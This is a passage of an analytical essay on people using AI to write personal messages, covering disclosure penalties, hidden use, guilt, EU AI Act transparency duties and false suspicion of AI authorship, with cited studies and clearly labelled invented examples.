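The counsellors weren't randomly assigned a way to respond, so those who handled the question well may have been better counsellors. It's still plausible that a direct answer helps. Participants in most experiments can't ask John or Alex anything, but Tom can ask Maya whether she wrote the apology, and her answer may matter more to him than the apology itself.

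*PeerPen* (2026) tested a writing aid for people who support others in online mental health communities. Participants found the aid useful but doubted they would use it. One said they would take a comment less seriously if they knew AI had written it, and another called such a comment "a violation of trust". Participants worried that a comment would stop being evidence that another person cared, not that it would be worse. Wojtowicz and DeDeo would explain their distrust the same way.

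### What couples report online

Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, collected 131 public items about AI in romantic messages, dating from 2023 to 2026. They selected 55 of about 200 Reddit posts and 41 of 300 videos, which they found with searches such as "used ChatGPT for apology" and "boyfriend using AI to text me". Each post or video had to describe someone using AI to draft, edit or interpret a message between romantic partners. The other 35 items were essays and news features.

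Senders mostly described AI as a translator. One knew they were sorry but couldn't find a way to say so without sounding defensive. Wang and Luppi call the effort of turning a feeling into words that a partner can receive "articulation labor", and they distinguish it from the effort of having the feeling. A sender can leave the wording to AI and still have the feeling, or as one user put it, "The feelings are mine."

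ChatGPT helped another user work out what they felt, as well as how to express it. They couldn't tell whether they were angry or just hurt until they had typed it out and ChatGPT had asked a question back.

Many recipients rejected the distinction. One woman discovered that her husband had used ChatGPT for "every card he's given me" and for months of apologies. The most popular comment on her post was mainly about the deception: "It's the lying about it that would be the dealbreaker for me." Another recipient asked why a partner couldn't have put "even a LITTLE soul into the apology". Unlike the responses in vignette experiments, these reactions came from people in real relationships, and they suggest that knowing someone well doesn't prevent the penalty. A discovery like the wife's can also change how someone sees years of earlier messages, an effect that single-message experiments can't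 measure.

Some couples reacted differently. One woman was annoyed that her husband had needed ChatGPT to write to her, but it led to some difficult conversations, and she decided that it showed he cared. Another couple, who kept arguing about chores, used ChatGPT's voice mode to "translate" each side to the other. The woman liked that "neither of us had to be the bad guy".

Wang and Luppi report that negative reactions to disclosure far outnumbered positive ones, but they don't give the counts. They chose items for variety and insight and make no claim about how common anything is. They acknowledge that their search terms probably turned up too many hidden and disputed uses. Several of the posts came from the forums AmIOverreacting and amiwrong, where people go because something has upset them.

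Complaints about AI-written messages can outnumber contented posts even when most people don't mind. As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 people learn that their partner used AI for a message, and only 200 of them mind. If one in 20 of those who mind posts about it, and one in 200 of those who don't, there will be 10 complaints and 4 contented posts.

The accounts are also one-sided. Only 26 of the 131 items came from recipients, while 62 came from people who had used AI themselves. Nobody could check whether the stories were true. The accounts are good evidence of the reasons people give for being hurt, but not of how many people are hurt.

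### People who ask AI for advice

Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist, told TIME that she sees people using chatbots to rehearse, "trying to get the words right before they risk the relationship". Some ask for a draft, while others want help deciding what to say and then write it themselves.

Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, use the term AI-guided communication for asking AI how to handle a conversation. Between June and August 2025 they interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30 who had done this, 21 of them Chinese. Participants typically asked the chatbot to analyse the situation, including what the other person might be feeling, before asking for strategies or practising the conversation. Many turned to it only when they had run out of other ideas. Some preferred it to friends, who tended to take their side.

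Wan and Hwang also asked participants how they would feel if someone else used AI to help communicate with them. A few disliked the idea. Phoebe thought such a person would be "taking a shortcut" in building a relationship with her, and Maggie called it perfunctory, although both had asked AI for advice themselves. But most saw it as a sign of effort. Cindy said it would show that a man wanted to keep the relationship going.

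Kelly, who was 26, found out that her mother had been asking AI how to talk to her. She said she "almost wanted to cry right then" because her mother was working so hard to get closer to her.

The wife with the ChatGPT cards felt almost the opposite. Both women had learned that someone they loved had consulted a chatbot about them, but Kelly's mother used it to work out how to talk to her daughter, while the husband used it to avoid writing to his wife.

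The kinder reactions in the interviews have other possible explanations. Everyone Wan and Hwang spoke to had used AI in this way, so they may have known that it can take time and thought, whereas someone who had never tried it might assume it takes a single click. They were also asked about AI tools that "assist" communication, which could include writing the message, but the interview had mostly been about advice by then, so they may have had advice in mind. Nationality and youth are less likely explanations, because the mostly Chinese students in the experiments Lee described also marked down messages with clear signs of AI help.

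The interviewees' reported benefits are also uncertain. About half saw little or no effect on their relationships. Those who thought AI had helped tended to use it less over time, often because they felt they had learned to manage without it.

### Advice and ghostwriting

Suppose Maya asks ChatGPT why Tom has gone quiet. It suggests that he may feel she put work before him, and she then writes him three clumsy sentences. Under any of the explanations for the disclosure penalty, she should face a much smaller one than if she had sent a draft by ChatGPT, because she wrote the message herself.

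Users themselves seem to treat formal and personal messages differently. Wan and Hwang's interviewees were happy to let AI write polite messages to a boss or tutor, but with friends, partners and family they mostly took ideas from it and chose their own words, because its wording sounded "machine-like". Wan and Hwang also cite research by Meng and colleagues, who found that people offering emotional support considered AI suggestions more helpful and authentic than text that AI had written or modified. Like the interviews, this finding reflects the opinions of people using AI.

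However, advice weakens one part of what Wojtowicz and DeDeo call mental proof. If ChatGPT told Maya why Tom was hurt, her apology no longer shows that she worked it out herself. Tom might not mind, since a friend could have told her the same thing and he cares that she understands it now.

Some recipients resent a partner's use of AI for advice as much as ghostwriting. Wang and Luppi quote a man from a VICE article whose girlfriend kept consulting ChatGPT about their relationship. He felt "ambushed with the thoughts and opinions of a robot" when they argued. A Reddit user complained that her partner turned to ChatGPT first in every argument: "ChatGPT doesn't have feelings, I DO". Both felt that a third party had joined the argument on their partner's side, though neither was objecting to a ghostwritten message.

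Asking an AI for advice can also expose more of the recipient's life than asking it for a draft. People paste in a partner's messages to find out what the partner meant, and one interviewee in a study of break-ups hesitated to do so because "it's also their texts". *Should ChatGPT Write Your Breakup Text?* (2024), from the same line of research, quotes another interviewee who would "feel weird" asking an AI whether to leave a partner.

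The setting may therefore matter as much as the kind of help. Kelly's mother asked AI for advice on getting closer to her daughter, while the girlfriend in the VICE article used it during a dispute. But Kelly is only one case, and she had asked AI for the same kind of advice herself.

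## Use, concealment and rules on disclosure

The husband who had ChatGPT write his cards and apologies did so for months before his wife found out and could object. This explains much of why people send more AI-written messages although so many dislike receiving them. The sender saves effort on every message but loses standing only if the recipient learns about the AI. That seems to be rare, because the University of Michigan reports that readers with no information about how a message was written assume a person wrote it.

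Use of AI for writing has kept growing. According to YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?*, the share of Americans who never use AI to write fell from 60% in August 2025 to 51% about a year later, while the share who use it at least weekly rose from 12% to 17%. The smaller fall that YouGov had measured by April might have been mostly chance, but a 9-point fall is too large to be mostly chance.

### Traces in public text

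Polls rely on people admitting what they do, so some researchers look for signs of AI in the text itself. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, examined hundreds of thousands of consumer complaints and company press releases, plus job adverts and United Nations press releases. Their method estimates how much of a large collection language models wrote or substantially changed, which is easier than deciding whether any one document is AI-written.

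*Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), a study of machine-written text on Reddit, cites an earlier estimate for the site. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and largest measurement, covering 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026.

| Text | Period | Estimated AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to a US financial regulator | August 2024 | 18% of text |
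| Press releases on Newswire | September 2024 | 24% of text |
| United Nations press releases | July–September 2024 | 14% of text |
| Job adverts from small firms | October 2023 | Just below 10% of text |
| Reddit posts | January 2022 – July 2024 | 2.5% of posts |
| Web pages | August 2026 | 24% of pages |

Reddit is the closest of these to conversation, and its share is by far the lowest. The figure is an average over a period that began ten months before ChatGPT was released, so the share at the end was probably higher. Even so, people seem to have adopted AI faster for institutional writing than for conversation, which is consistent with their feeling freer to use it when nobody's feelings are involved.

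Ordinary people write the complaints about their own problems. Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI text in complaints from areas with fewer university graduates (19.9%) than in those from areas with more (17.4%). This compares areas, not individuals, but it fits the idea that chatbots help people who find formal letters difficult.

Liang and colleagues saw rapid growth in 2023 and then very little. In the complaints, the share was 15.3% in August 2023 and 17.7% a year later. Growth may have slowed because most willing users had already started, or because newer models write text that is harder to recognise. Visokay and colleagues found that growth sped up on web pages. The share of pages containing AI-generated or AI-edited text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has risen by 8.1 points a year since.

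The two results don't necessarily conflict. Visokay and colleagues counted all the pages that a web crawler found, old and new, so their share of AI text can keep rising even if the share among new pages stays level. They also corrected for detection errors, partly by running their detectors on pages from before 2022, when nearly all text flagged as AI-written had to be a false alarm.

None of this measures private messages, which researchers outside the email and messaging companies can't read. The least connected websites, which include small businesses and personal pages, had an AI share of 27.5%, but a small business's home page is an advertisement and gives little evidence of how its owner writes to friends.

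### What people expect of others

Using AI may feel more excusable to people who believe everyone else does it. Purcell, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations*, studied both what people find acceptable and what they think others do. Setionago notes that the researchers collected the data in 2021 and 2022, before most people had tried a chatbot.

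In their first study, 477 British adults saw six examples of tools that change a person's text, voice or appearance on video. They rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was to use each tool openly and secretly. Open use scored 3.41 and secret use 2.72. They also rated others as more likely to use such tools (3.73) than they were themselves (2.80).

Asking about open and secret use one after the other strongly suggests to people that the difference matters. So in the second study, each of 765 American adults judged only open use or only secret use, and thought only about themselves or only about others. This time, open use scored 57 out of 100 for acceptability and secret use 54, a difference that could be due to chance. People seem to object to secrecy mainly when something makes them think about it, much as readers of Alex's emails did with AI.

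The gap between oneself and others remained large:

| Average rating, 0–100 | Own use | Others' use |
|---|---|---|
| How likely | 40 | 71 |
| How acceptable | 53 | 58 |

Purcell and colleagues conclude that people overestimate how much others use these tools, but participants may instead have understated their own use. The question was also vague. Someone asked how likely "others" are to use a tool could sensibly answer "very", since some of them certainly will.

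They also argue that people expect others to use AI irresponsibly, without much regard for whether it is acceptable. Their evidence is that participants who rated a tool 10 points more acceptable also rated their own use about 8 points more likely, but other people's use only about 3 points more likely. This evidence seems weak. A person's opinion of a tool naturally predicts her own behaviour better than other people's, because they have their own opinions, and she may expect them to follow those quite responsibly.

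The office workers in Cardon and Coman's study judged AI use more leniently when they imagined it was their own. Participants here were slightly stricter with themselves, by about 5 points. The results probably differ because the office workers were asked how sincere a message was, and most people know whether they mean what they send.

### Guilt and a box of secrets

People seem to feel guilty about sending heartfelt messages written by AI. *Greed, Guilt, and Generative AI* (Hass, 2026) reports five experiments on such messages, including birthday cards and love letters. Participants who imagined sending one felt guiltier if a chatbot had written it than if they had written it themselves.

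Givi, Kirk and Hass (2026) explain in *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* that the researchers then varied the situation to find out where the guilt came from. Buying a card with a printed verse caused no guilt, although that also takes little effort. Having a friend secretly write the message caused just as much guilt as using AI, so the guilt wasn't specific to AI. Guilt was weaker when the message was never delivered and when the recipient was an acquaintance. The remaining explanation is dishonesty towards someone close. Givi and colleagues attribute the guilt to a "source-credit discrepancy", a gap between who wrote the words and who seems to have written them.

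However, Claessens and colleagues found that recipients think less of people who use AI, even those who are open about it. Confessing could therefore relieve Maya without satisfying Tom. In TechRadar's *I write about AI for a living*, Hass similarly expects that telling the recipient would reduce the sender's guilt, but if the recipient feels let down, the sender may feel guilty about that instead.

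These participants only imagined sending the messages. Some evidence about real secrets comes from a project by the artist Olivia Tai and Sarah Newman, who directs art and education at metaLAB, a research group at Harvard. They put out a box and invite people to confess anonymously how they use AI. Tai has done this more than a dozen times in the San Francisco Bay Area, New York and Denver. One confession printed by ABC News reads, "I had ChatGPT date my boyfriend. Every text." Someone else had AI write an 80th birthday letter to a girlfriend's grandmother. Harvard Gazette's *Do you have a guilty AI secret?* (2026) also describes a person who wrote official policy language with AI "without necessarily disclosing".

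Tai took people's willingness to call these confessions as a sign that they felt at least a little guilty. But the sign beside the box read "Confession box: Everyone has an AI secret", which invites people to sound guilty. The notes show what kinds of secrets people keep, but it takes a survey to show how common they are. In June 2026, 9% of American adults told YouGov that they had hidden how much they used AI from a partner or relative. The figure was 18% among under-30s and 28% among people who used AI several times a day. The question covered all uses of AI, not just writing messages, so some of these people may have been hiding a chatbot companion or their use of AI for homework.

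*Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024) collected 125 real cases of hidden use, many in academic writing and at work, from a survey of 180 users. It attributes the secrecy to users' judgments of their own use, such as guilt, and to their fear of how others would judge it. Experiments on the disclosure penalty largely justify that fear.

TechRadar's *Half of adults admit they would publish work created mainly by AI* describes a July 2026 poll of 7,200 adults in the United States, Europe and Latin America by Use.AI, a company that sells access to AI models. The "half" in the title is the 46% who would not reveal AI's role in work under their own name, while 54% thought other people should disclose it.

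Use.AI's figures don't show that people want disclosure from everyone but themselves, although The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* takes them as proof. The 46% who would hide AI use and the 54% who want disclosure could be entirely different people. To show a double standard, Use.AI would have to publish how many people gave both answers, as the Indian dating survey did. It also didn't disclose how it chose its respondents, so even the 46% is unreliable.

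In the same survey, 69% said that work belongs to them if they gave the instructions and approved the final version, which may help explain how people avoid feeling guilty. On Hass's account, people who see a message that way have nothing to feel guilty about, because they see no gap between the apparent writer and the real one.

### When hiding it pays

The numbers below illustrate Maya's choice. They are invented, and they measure in points the goodwill she gains from Tom and the effort she puts in.

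| What happens (invented numbers) | Tom's goodwill | Maya's effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| She writes the apology herself | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| She uses AI and says so | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| She uses AI, hides it, and Tom never learns | 10 | −1 | 9 |
| She uses AI, hides it, and Tom finds out | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The sizes are made up, but the order of the goodwill figures matches what the experiments found.

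If p is the probability that Tom finds out, hiding is worth on average:

9 × (1 − p) + (−1) × p = 9 − 10p

Hiding the AI's help gives Maya a higher expected score than writing the apology herself (5 points) if p, the chance that Tom finds out, is below 40%. It also beats telling him (3 points) if p is below 60%. Telling him is the worst of the three choices until p passes 60%, and even then writing the apology herself is better. Telling him would be her best choice only if writing were very hard for her, say 8 points of effort, and Tom were also likely to find out.

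Three things can reverse this. The first is the harm done by being found out. If Maya would lose 20 points of goodwill that she already had, the last row falls to −21 and hiding beats writing only when p is below about 13%. A stranger on a dating app has much less goodwill to withdraw than a spouse.

Guilt may also stop people from hiding their AI use, even when they know nobody would notice. If guilt takes 3 points off Maya's payoff, hiding the AI is better for her than writing the message herself only when p is below 10%. If it takes off more than 4, writing the message herself is always better, even if Tom suspects nothing.

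The third is repetition. If Maya sends Tom 20 such messages, each with a separate 5% risk of discovery, the chance that he finds out at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. He may then reconsider the others, as the wife with the ChatGPT cards presumably did.

Schilke and Reimann (2025) found in *The transparency dilemma* that people who used AI lost more trust when somebody else exposed it than when they disclosed it themselves. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in a professor dropped 16% when they learned about AI grading, investors trusted firms 18% less after the firms' adverts disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

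Exposure is worse for a sender than disclosure, but hiding AI use only risks exposure. Schilke and Reimann didn't measure how often senders are found out, so their results don't show whether disclosure is the better choice. Any of the outcomes in the table is compatible with them. The results also mostly concern professional roles. In a marriage, the lie itself may matter more, as it did to the Reddit commenter who called it the real dealbreaker.

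Changing the wording of a disclosure didn't prevent the loss of trust, and neither did making disclosure compulsory. Verdict reports that trust fell when people disclosed using AI for proofreading or suggestions about structure, as well as for drafting. This is a harsher result than for JT's work email, which lost almost nothing when AI had only refined it. One possible reason is that a disclosure makes people wonder what else the AI did. People with a favourable attitude to technology lost less trust, but still lost some.

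### Etiquette, offices and schools

Newman says that people don't know what the rules are, and that there are no shared norms yet about when to disclose AI use. She expects these norms to become clearer over the coming months and years. Until then, she suggests that people thinking of using AI for their wedding vows, for example, ask themselves whether they would be comfortable telling their partner, and not use it if they wouldn't.

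The test is useful because people can apply it without a theory of authorship. Its weakness is that it depends on the sender's conscience, so a shameless person passes easily and a dyslexic person who is embarrassed about needing help with spelling may fail. Tai and Claessens both told ABC News that AI help could be justified for people with learning disabilities and for couples who don't share a native language.

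Hass advises treating AI as a "thinking partner rather than a ghostwriter". She tells her students to make their own honest attempt before asking AI to sharpen it. Givi and colleagues likewise recommend adding details that only the sender would know. Such details are weaker evidence of the sender's effort now that an AI agent can find them in someone's messages, but a sender who comes up with them still does some of the thinking that the recipient cares about.

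Employees hide AI use mainly because they fear for their careers, not because they don't know they should disclose it, according to a Harvard Business Review analysis cited by The Next Web. Clearer rules may therefore do little to stop them hiding it. The University of Arizona says there is no consensus on whether employers should require disclosure or leave it to each person. The finding that compulsory disclosure doesn't protect trust is evidence against the hope that people will stop minding AI use once everyone has to disclose it.

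Schools often have rules on AI for students but none for teachers. Leah Plunkett, who teaches at Harvard Law School and works with schools, told the Harvard Gazette that teenagers watch closely for signs that adults use the AI tools they forbid. She argues that people in different roles have always used different tools, but finds this hard to convey.

In Punjab, two international examination boards regulated what the teachers' students could do with AI, but the province's school department had issued no official guidelines for teachers. Between March and October 2026, Farooq and colleagues interviewed the 13 teachers, four administrators and one student. They asked whether students should know when a teacher uses AI to draft personal feedback on a weak essay and then edits it, or uses AI to help mark a short quiz and then checks the result.

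Participants took disclosure to mean telling students whether the teacher had reviewed the work. The label "AI-assisted" alone leaves that out, which may be why it alarms people. "I drafted this with AI and checked it against your essay" gives students the information they want. But checking was not always enough. Several government-school teachers refused to mark quizzes with AI, even when they had the answer key, because they expected students to look for signs of the teacher's own effort. If students look for effort in quiz marking, people must look for it even more in an apology, where "I checked it" sounds almost insulting.

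Companies that build the tools also set norms, mainly through default settings. For example, when Claude asks a user to approve each email before it goes out, the setting protects the sender from saying something they didn't intend, but the recipient still doesn't learn that AI was involved.

### What European law requires

The European Union has gone furthest in making disclosure a legal duty. The law firm Reed Smith lists four transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. "Providers" are the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, and "deployers" are those who use them.

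1. Providers of systems that deal directly with people must make sure that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious.
2. Providers of systems that generate text, images, sound or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it. Help with standard editing is exempt.
3. Deployers of systems that read people's emotions or sort people by physical traits must inform the people concerned.
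4. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, and must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The duty for text falls away if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission published its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) less than two weeks before that date. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

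The EU AI Act's duty to disclose AI use is much narrower for messages between people than some summaries suggest. emailexpert's *Brussels publishes AI Act transparency guidelines with two weeks to run*, for example, says that the article requires people to know when AI has generated or altered content. But someone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity doesn't count as a deployer under the act, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes. If Maya and Tom lived in Lisbon, she could send him a wholly AI-written apology without telling him that AI wrote it.

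A manager who sends AI-written praise is acting in a professional capacity, but the duty on published text doesn't cover an email to a team because it doesn't inform the public. A politician's AI-written statement on a public issue might fall under the duty, but statements are exempt if someone reviews them and takes responsibility for them, as happens in nearly every campaign. The law therefore generally doesn't require disclosure for the kind of text that Americans told Pew they would mind most.

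The duty to mark output applies to Maya's apology because it falls on the company behind the chatbot, not on her. The mark is unlikely to help Tom, though, because it is meant for software to read, and a tag stored in a file is lost when Maya copies the words into a text message. A watermark hidden in the choice of words could survive copying, but three sentences contain few words in which to hide one.

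The agent that answers Tom while Maya sleeps is a harder case. Tom is then dealing directly with an AI system, and the first duty, read literally, would require the provider to make sure he knows that. The Commission's final guidelines include specific wording on AI agents, according to Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). If regulators read the duty this way, European law would treat an AI agent that sends its own messages differently from a person who sends messages written by AI.

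### Whether disclosure should be routine

The best argument for routine disclosure is that it would protect people who write their own messages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that chatbots wrote 30 of every 100 apologies and nobody disclosed it. Every recipient should then allow for a 30% chance that the apology is AI-written, including the 70 who received one that a person wrote. If 20 of the 30 AI users disclosed it, only 10 of the remaining 80 apologies (12.5%) would be AI-written, so even partial compliance would make an unlabelled apology more credible.

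The best argument against this norm comes from the same numbers. The 20 people who disclosed would all incur the penalty, while the 10 who kept quiet would benefit from the extra trust created by the others' honesty, and readers would have little chance of catching them. This makes the norm hard to sustain without some way to check compliance.

A disclosure rule would also burden people with good reasons for using AI. A dyslexic sender would have to mention the help in every message, and experiments by Claessens and colleagues suggest that senders are still penalised when they have a good reason. Labels may also do harm beyond the message. Andrew Deck, who covers AI in journalism for Harvard's Nieman Journalism Lab, told the Harvard Gazette that labels can signal to readers that they should be more sceptical, at a time when some audiences already assume that real reporting is AI-generated.

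Ghostwriting is an imperfect precedent for concealing AI use, though defenders of silence often point out that politicians and celebrities have long used ghostwriters without labeling every speech. Whoopi Goldberg admitted some misgivings, in the last chapter of her ghostwritten book, about not having written it herself (Fortune, 2026). People generally know that celebrities use ghostwriters, whereas few of Tom's friends have ever employed one. Hass's participants felt just as guilty about secretly using a friend's help as about secretly using a chatbot's.

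Requiring a label on every message that AI has touched therefore seems a poor rule. The few cases that matter would be hard to notice among thousands of labeled meeting reminders and messages with corrected commas. A duty to answer truthfully when someone asks is easier to defend. It applies only when a recipient cares enough to ask, it leaves spelling help alone, and it forbids false denials, which recipients seem to resent most. If Tom asks Maya whether she wrote the apology herself, she can explain what she did and what the chatbot did, which a label would not have shown.

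## Wrong suspicion and changes in how people write

If Maya wrote the apology herself but Tom suspects she used ChatGPT, she can only deny it. Her denial helps only if he believes it, and she would say the same thing if she were lying. People who never use a chatbot can therefore face distrust because others use one.

### Who comes under suspicion

Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, tested whether readers suspect some people of using AI more than others, and how the suspicion harms them. They ran three experiments with American adults recruited through Prolific. Each participant reviewed four invented freelance marketers, each with a name, a photo and a press release as a writing sample. The names and photos varied the freelancers' apparent gender in the first experiment (334 participants), race in the second (334) and nationality in the third (272).

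People had written all the press releases. The researchers edited half of them by hand to sound like AI, mostly by padding sentences and replacing common words with rare ones. In an advertisement for a mobile game, for example, "friendly villagers" became "affable villagers". Participants then judged whether AI had written each sample, rated its quality and said, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely they were to hire the freelancer.

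| Experiment | Freelancer presented as | Thought AI wrote the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Man | 42.2% |
| Gender | Woman | 35.3% |
| Race | White | 40.2% |
| Race | Black | 37.2% |
| Nationality | East Asian | 42.0% |
| Nationality | White American | 35.1% |

All these suspicions were wrong. They were far more common than they would be for an ordinary email, because the researchers had told participants that the freelancers might have used AI.

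The gap between men and women is probably real, but it appeared only when the writing sounded like AI. The racial gap could be chance, because the difference for East Asian names was no longer statistically significant once Kadoma and colleagues allowed for writing style. They suggest that participants may have thought men and Asian people were keener on technology, or assumed that someone with an East Asian name needed help with English.

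Participants who didn't suspect AI rated their likelihood of hiring at about 70 to 80 out of 100, and those who strongly suspected it rated theirs at about 40. The drop was about the same for every group, so a group loses more only if people suspect it more often. The extra loss for men is small. If suspicion lowers the likelihood of hiring by 35 points and people suspect men 6.9 percentage points more often, men lose an average of about 2.4 more points (0.069 × 35).

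Even that figure holds only if suspicion caused the drop, which is as uncertain here as it was for the suspected partners in live conversations. The study also involved no real hiring.

Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, showed 1,970 people the same human-written health article and varied the author's apparent race and gender. Some readers also saw a line saying that AI tools had helped. That line lowered ratings by less than 0.15 points on a 7-point scale, and by about the same amount whoever the author appeared to be. But the experiment tested the effect of disclosing AI use, not of readers suspecting it, and it didn't vary the author's nationality or first language.

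Research summaries may attract more suspicion than personal emails. In *LLM or Human?*, readers who weren't told how a summary had been written often suspected AI, even when a person had written all of it. Readers who were told that AI had helped trusted the summary more, although disclosing AI use usually lowers trust. Perhaps people now expect AI in academic writing and are relieved when an author admits it.

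### Writing that seems out of place

Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, compared the reasons students and Wikipedia editors give for suspecting AI. They surveyed 74 school and university students in Vermont and collected 11,882 cases in which editors had flagged a page as AI-generated. Students took neutral, unemotional writing as a sign of AI, while editors took enthusiastic, promotional writing as one. Morgenstern and colleagues conclude that people often suspect AI when a text doesn't suit its setting. Enthusiasm is out of place in an encyclopedia, as is an encyclopedic tone in a message from a friend.

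If that is right, people who write to friends in an unusually formal way are at particular risk of being wrongly suspected of using AI. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, cite the case of a professor falsely accused of using AI to write emails. The professor attributed this to being autistic and said that other autistic people often have the same experience.

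Chambers and Kelley tested the idea on software by running about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it amounts to four posts in a thousand, and the detector is badly out of date. The test doesn't show whether human readers also make this mistake more often with autistic people's writing.

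Someone who says a message sounds like AI may be criticizing the writing rather than claiming that AI wrote it. Morgenstern and colleagues showed students a short conversation in which one person says "this feels very chatgpt", and some students took the remark as a put-down. If Tom said this about Maya's apology, he might mean only that it was cold, so proving that she wrote it wouldn't help her much.

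### Changing style to avoid suspicion

In a survey of 12,657 people in the United States, Europe and Latin America, 46% worried that others could mistake their own unaided writing for AI's, and 39% had changed how they write messages, posts or work documents to avoid sounding like AI. The survey appears in the 2026 release *People are starting to fear sounding like AI* from Use.AI, which sells AI tools and also ran the poll on hiding AI use.

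These figures need some caution because Use.AI benefits if people come to see the stigma around AI as excessive, and the release doesn't explain how the company found its respondents. TechRadar's *Study finds people are starting to fear sounding like AI* attributes the worry to professional content creators, but the release doesn't identify the respondents as creators.

The 39% also includes both people who write everything themselves and don't want to be falsely accused of using AI, and people who use AI and want to hide it. Use.AI describes people cutting sentences, removing long dashes and adding small imperfections, and TechRadar describes workers doing the same to text that AI produced.

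A writer at McGill University describes changing their style after teachers and reviewers began using AI detectors. To avoid being flagged, the writer gave up semicolons, dashes and long sentences in a row.

The em dash has the worst reputation of the supposed signs of AI writing. Drucker (2026), in *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?*, reports that social media users accused Nike of using AI in May 2026 because of a dash in a post about the tennis player Jannik Sinner. The post also included "This isn't just history", a phrasing that people associate with chatbots. Miranda (2026), in *The Em Dash Is Only an AI Fingerprint If You Didn't Already*, complains that readers say his posts sound like AI, although he picked up the dash from William Zinsser's guide *On Writing Well*.

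Many people are in Miranda's position. In August 2025, 41% of Americans told YouGov that they used dashes at least somewhat often, although some may have been thinking of hyphens. The share was 54% among self-described very good writers and 21% among those who said they were not very good or not at all good. Since good writers are no more likely than bad ones to use AI, readers who treat dashes as evidence of AI use will wrongly suspect good writers most often.

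The dash's reputation as a sign of AI writing had some basis. Dashes appear about twice as often on web pages as they did in 2023, according to a Pew study summarised in EMARKETER's *AI-written content floods the web, raising the value of proprietary brand assets*. But the newest models have largely dropped them. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the long dash 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT.

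A dash can therefore be evidence that a person wrote something. Suppose Astra wrote 30 of every 100 articles, people wrote the other 70, and all were equally long. For every 70 dashes from people, there would be 30 × 0.12 = 3.6 from Astra. The chance that a given dash came from Astra would be about 5% (3.6 ÷ 73.6), compared with 30% for a passage picked at random. The chance would be higher if people used older models, and the result may not hold for texts to friends because Graphite studied articles.

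Other signs of AI writing have replaced the em dash. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, reports that Graphite still found 2,548 words, phrases and sentence patterns at least twice as common in that model's articles as in human ones. Avoiding all of them in a personal message would be impractical.

### Picking up the habits of AI

Other writers are moving towards AI's style. Omni Calculator's *Is AI Killing Your Workplace Personality?* surveyed 921 American workers in June 2026, and 30% said they sometimes or often caught themselves writing or talking in an "AI style" without using a tool. In Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026), Morteza Dehghani of the University of Southern California, who oversaw a study of AI's influence on language, said that people who don't use AI start writing more like the models because they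 want their writing to sound powerful.

According to Use.AI, people shorten their sentences to avoid sounding like AI, while 43% of workers surveyed by Omni Calculator said they had started writing shorter, cleaner sentences because of AI. A reader can't tell from a short sentence which of these has happened.

Workers have a reason to keep their writing rough. About half (51%) would rather receive a slightly messy message that a coworker clearly wrote than a flawless one from AI, while 25% preferred the flawless one. Among those aged 18 to 29, 61% preferred the messy message. These young workers were also twice as likely as those aged 46 to 61 to think that a coworker who used AI "didn't care enough to write it themselves" (44% vs. 22%). The national polls included no similar question, so this is some of the most direct evidence that young adults are harsher judges of people who use AI to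 write messages, at least at work.

The preference for messy messages probably won't protect honest writers for long, because anyone can ask a chatbot to add a typo.

### Second-language and dyslexic writers

Readers already penalize people who write in a second language for their mistakes. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Language Barrier to AI Bias* (2025) describes a study in which reviewers rated abstracts higher for scientific quality when the English sounded native, although the science was identical. Röttger and colleagues found that AI makes readers far more likely to take a writer for a native speaker, so it can remove much of this disadvantage. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) found that some second-language students see language models as a way to compete on equal terms, but that students were reluctant to disclose their use for fear of judgement.

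But readers can learn to treat the improved style as a new clue to where a writer comes from. Lepp and Smith (2025), in *You Cannot Sound Like GPT*, analysed almost 80,000 peer reviews from a large computer science conference. Reviewers criticised the writing more when the authors worked in countries where English is less widely spoken, and ChatGPT's arrival changed this only slightly. In interviews, reviewers said they now took a "ChatGPT style" as a clue to where authors came from. Authors therefore had to remove traces of AI as well as of their first language. Friends would presumably be less critical than peer reviewers, who are looking for faults.

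Detection software may flag second-language writers' work as AI-written even when they don't use AI. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) describes a 2023 test of seven detectors on English essays by Chinese students. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the essays, while the seven rarely flagged essays by native speakers. The usual explanation is that many detectors flag predictable wording, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably.

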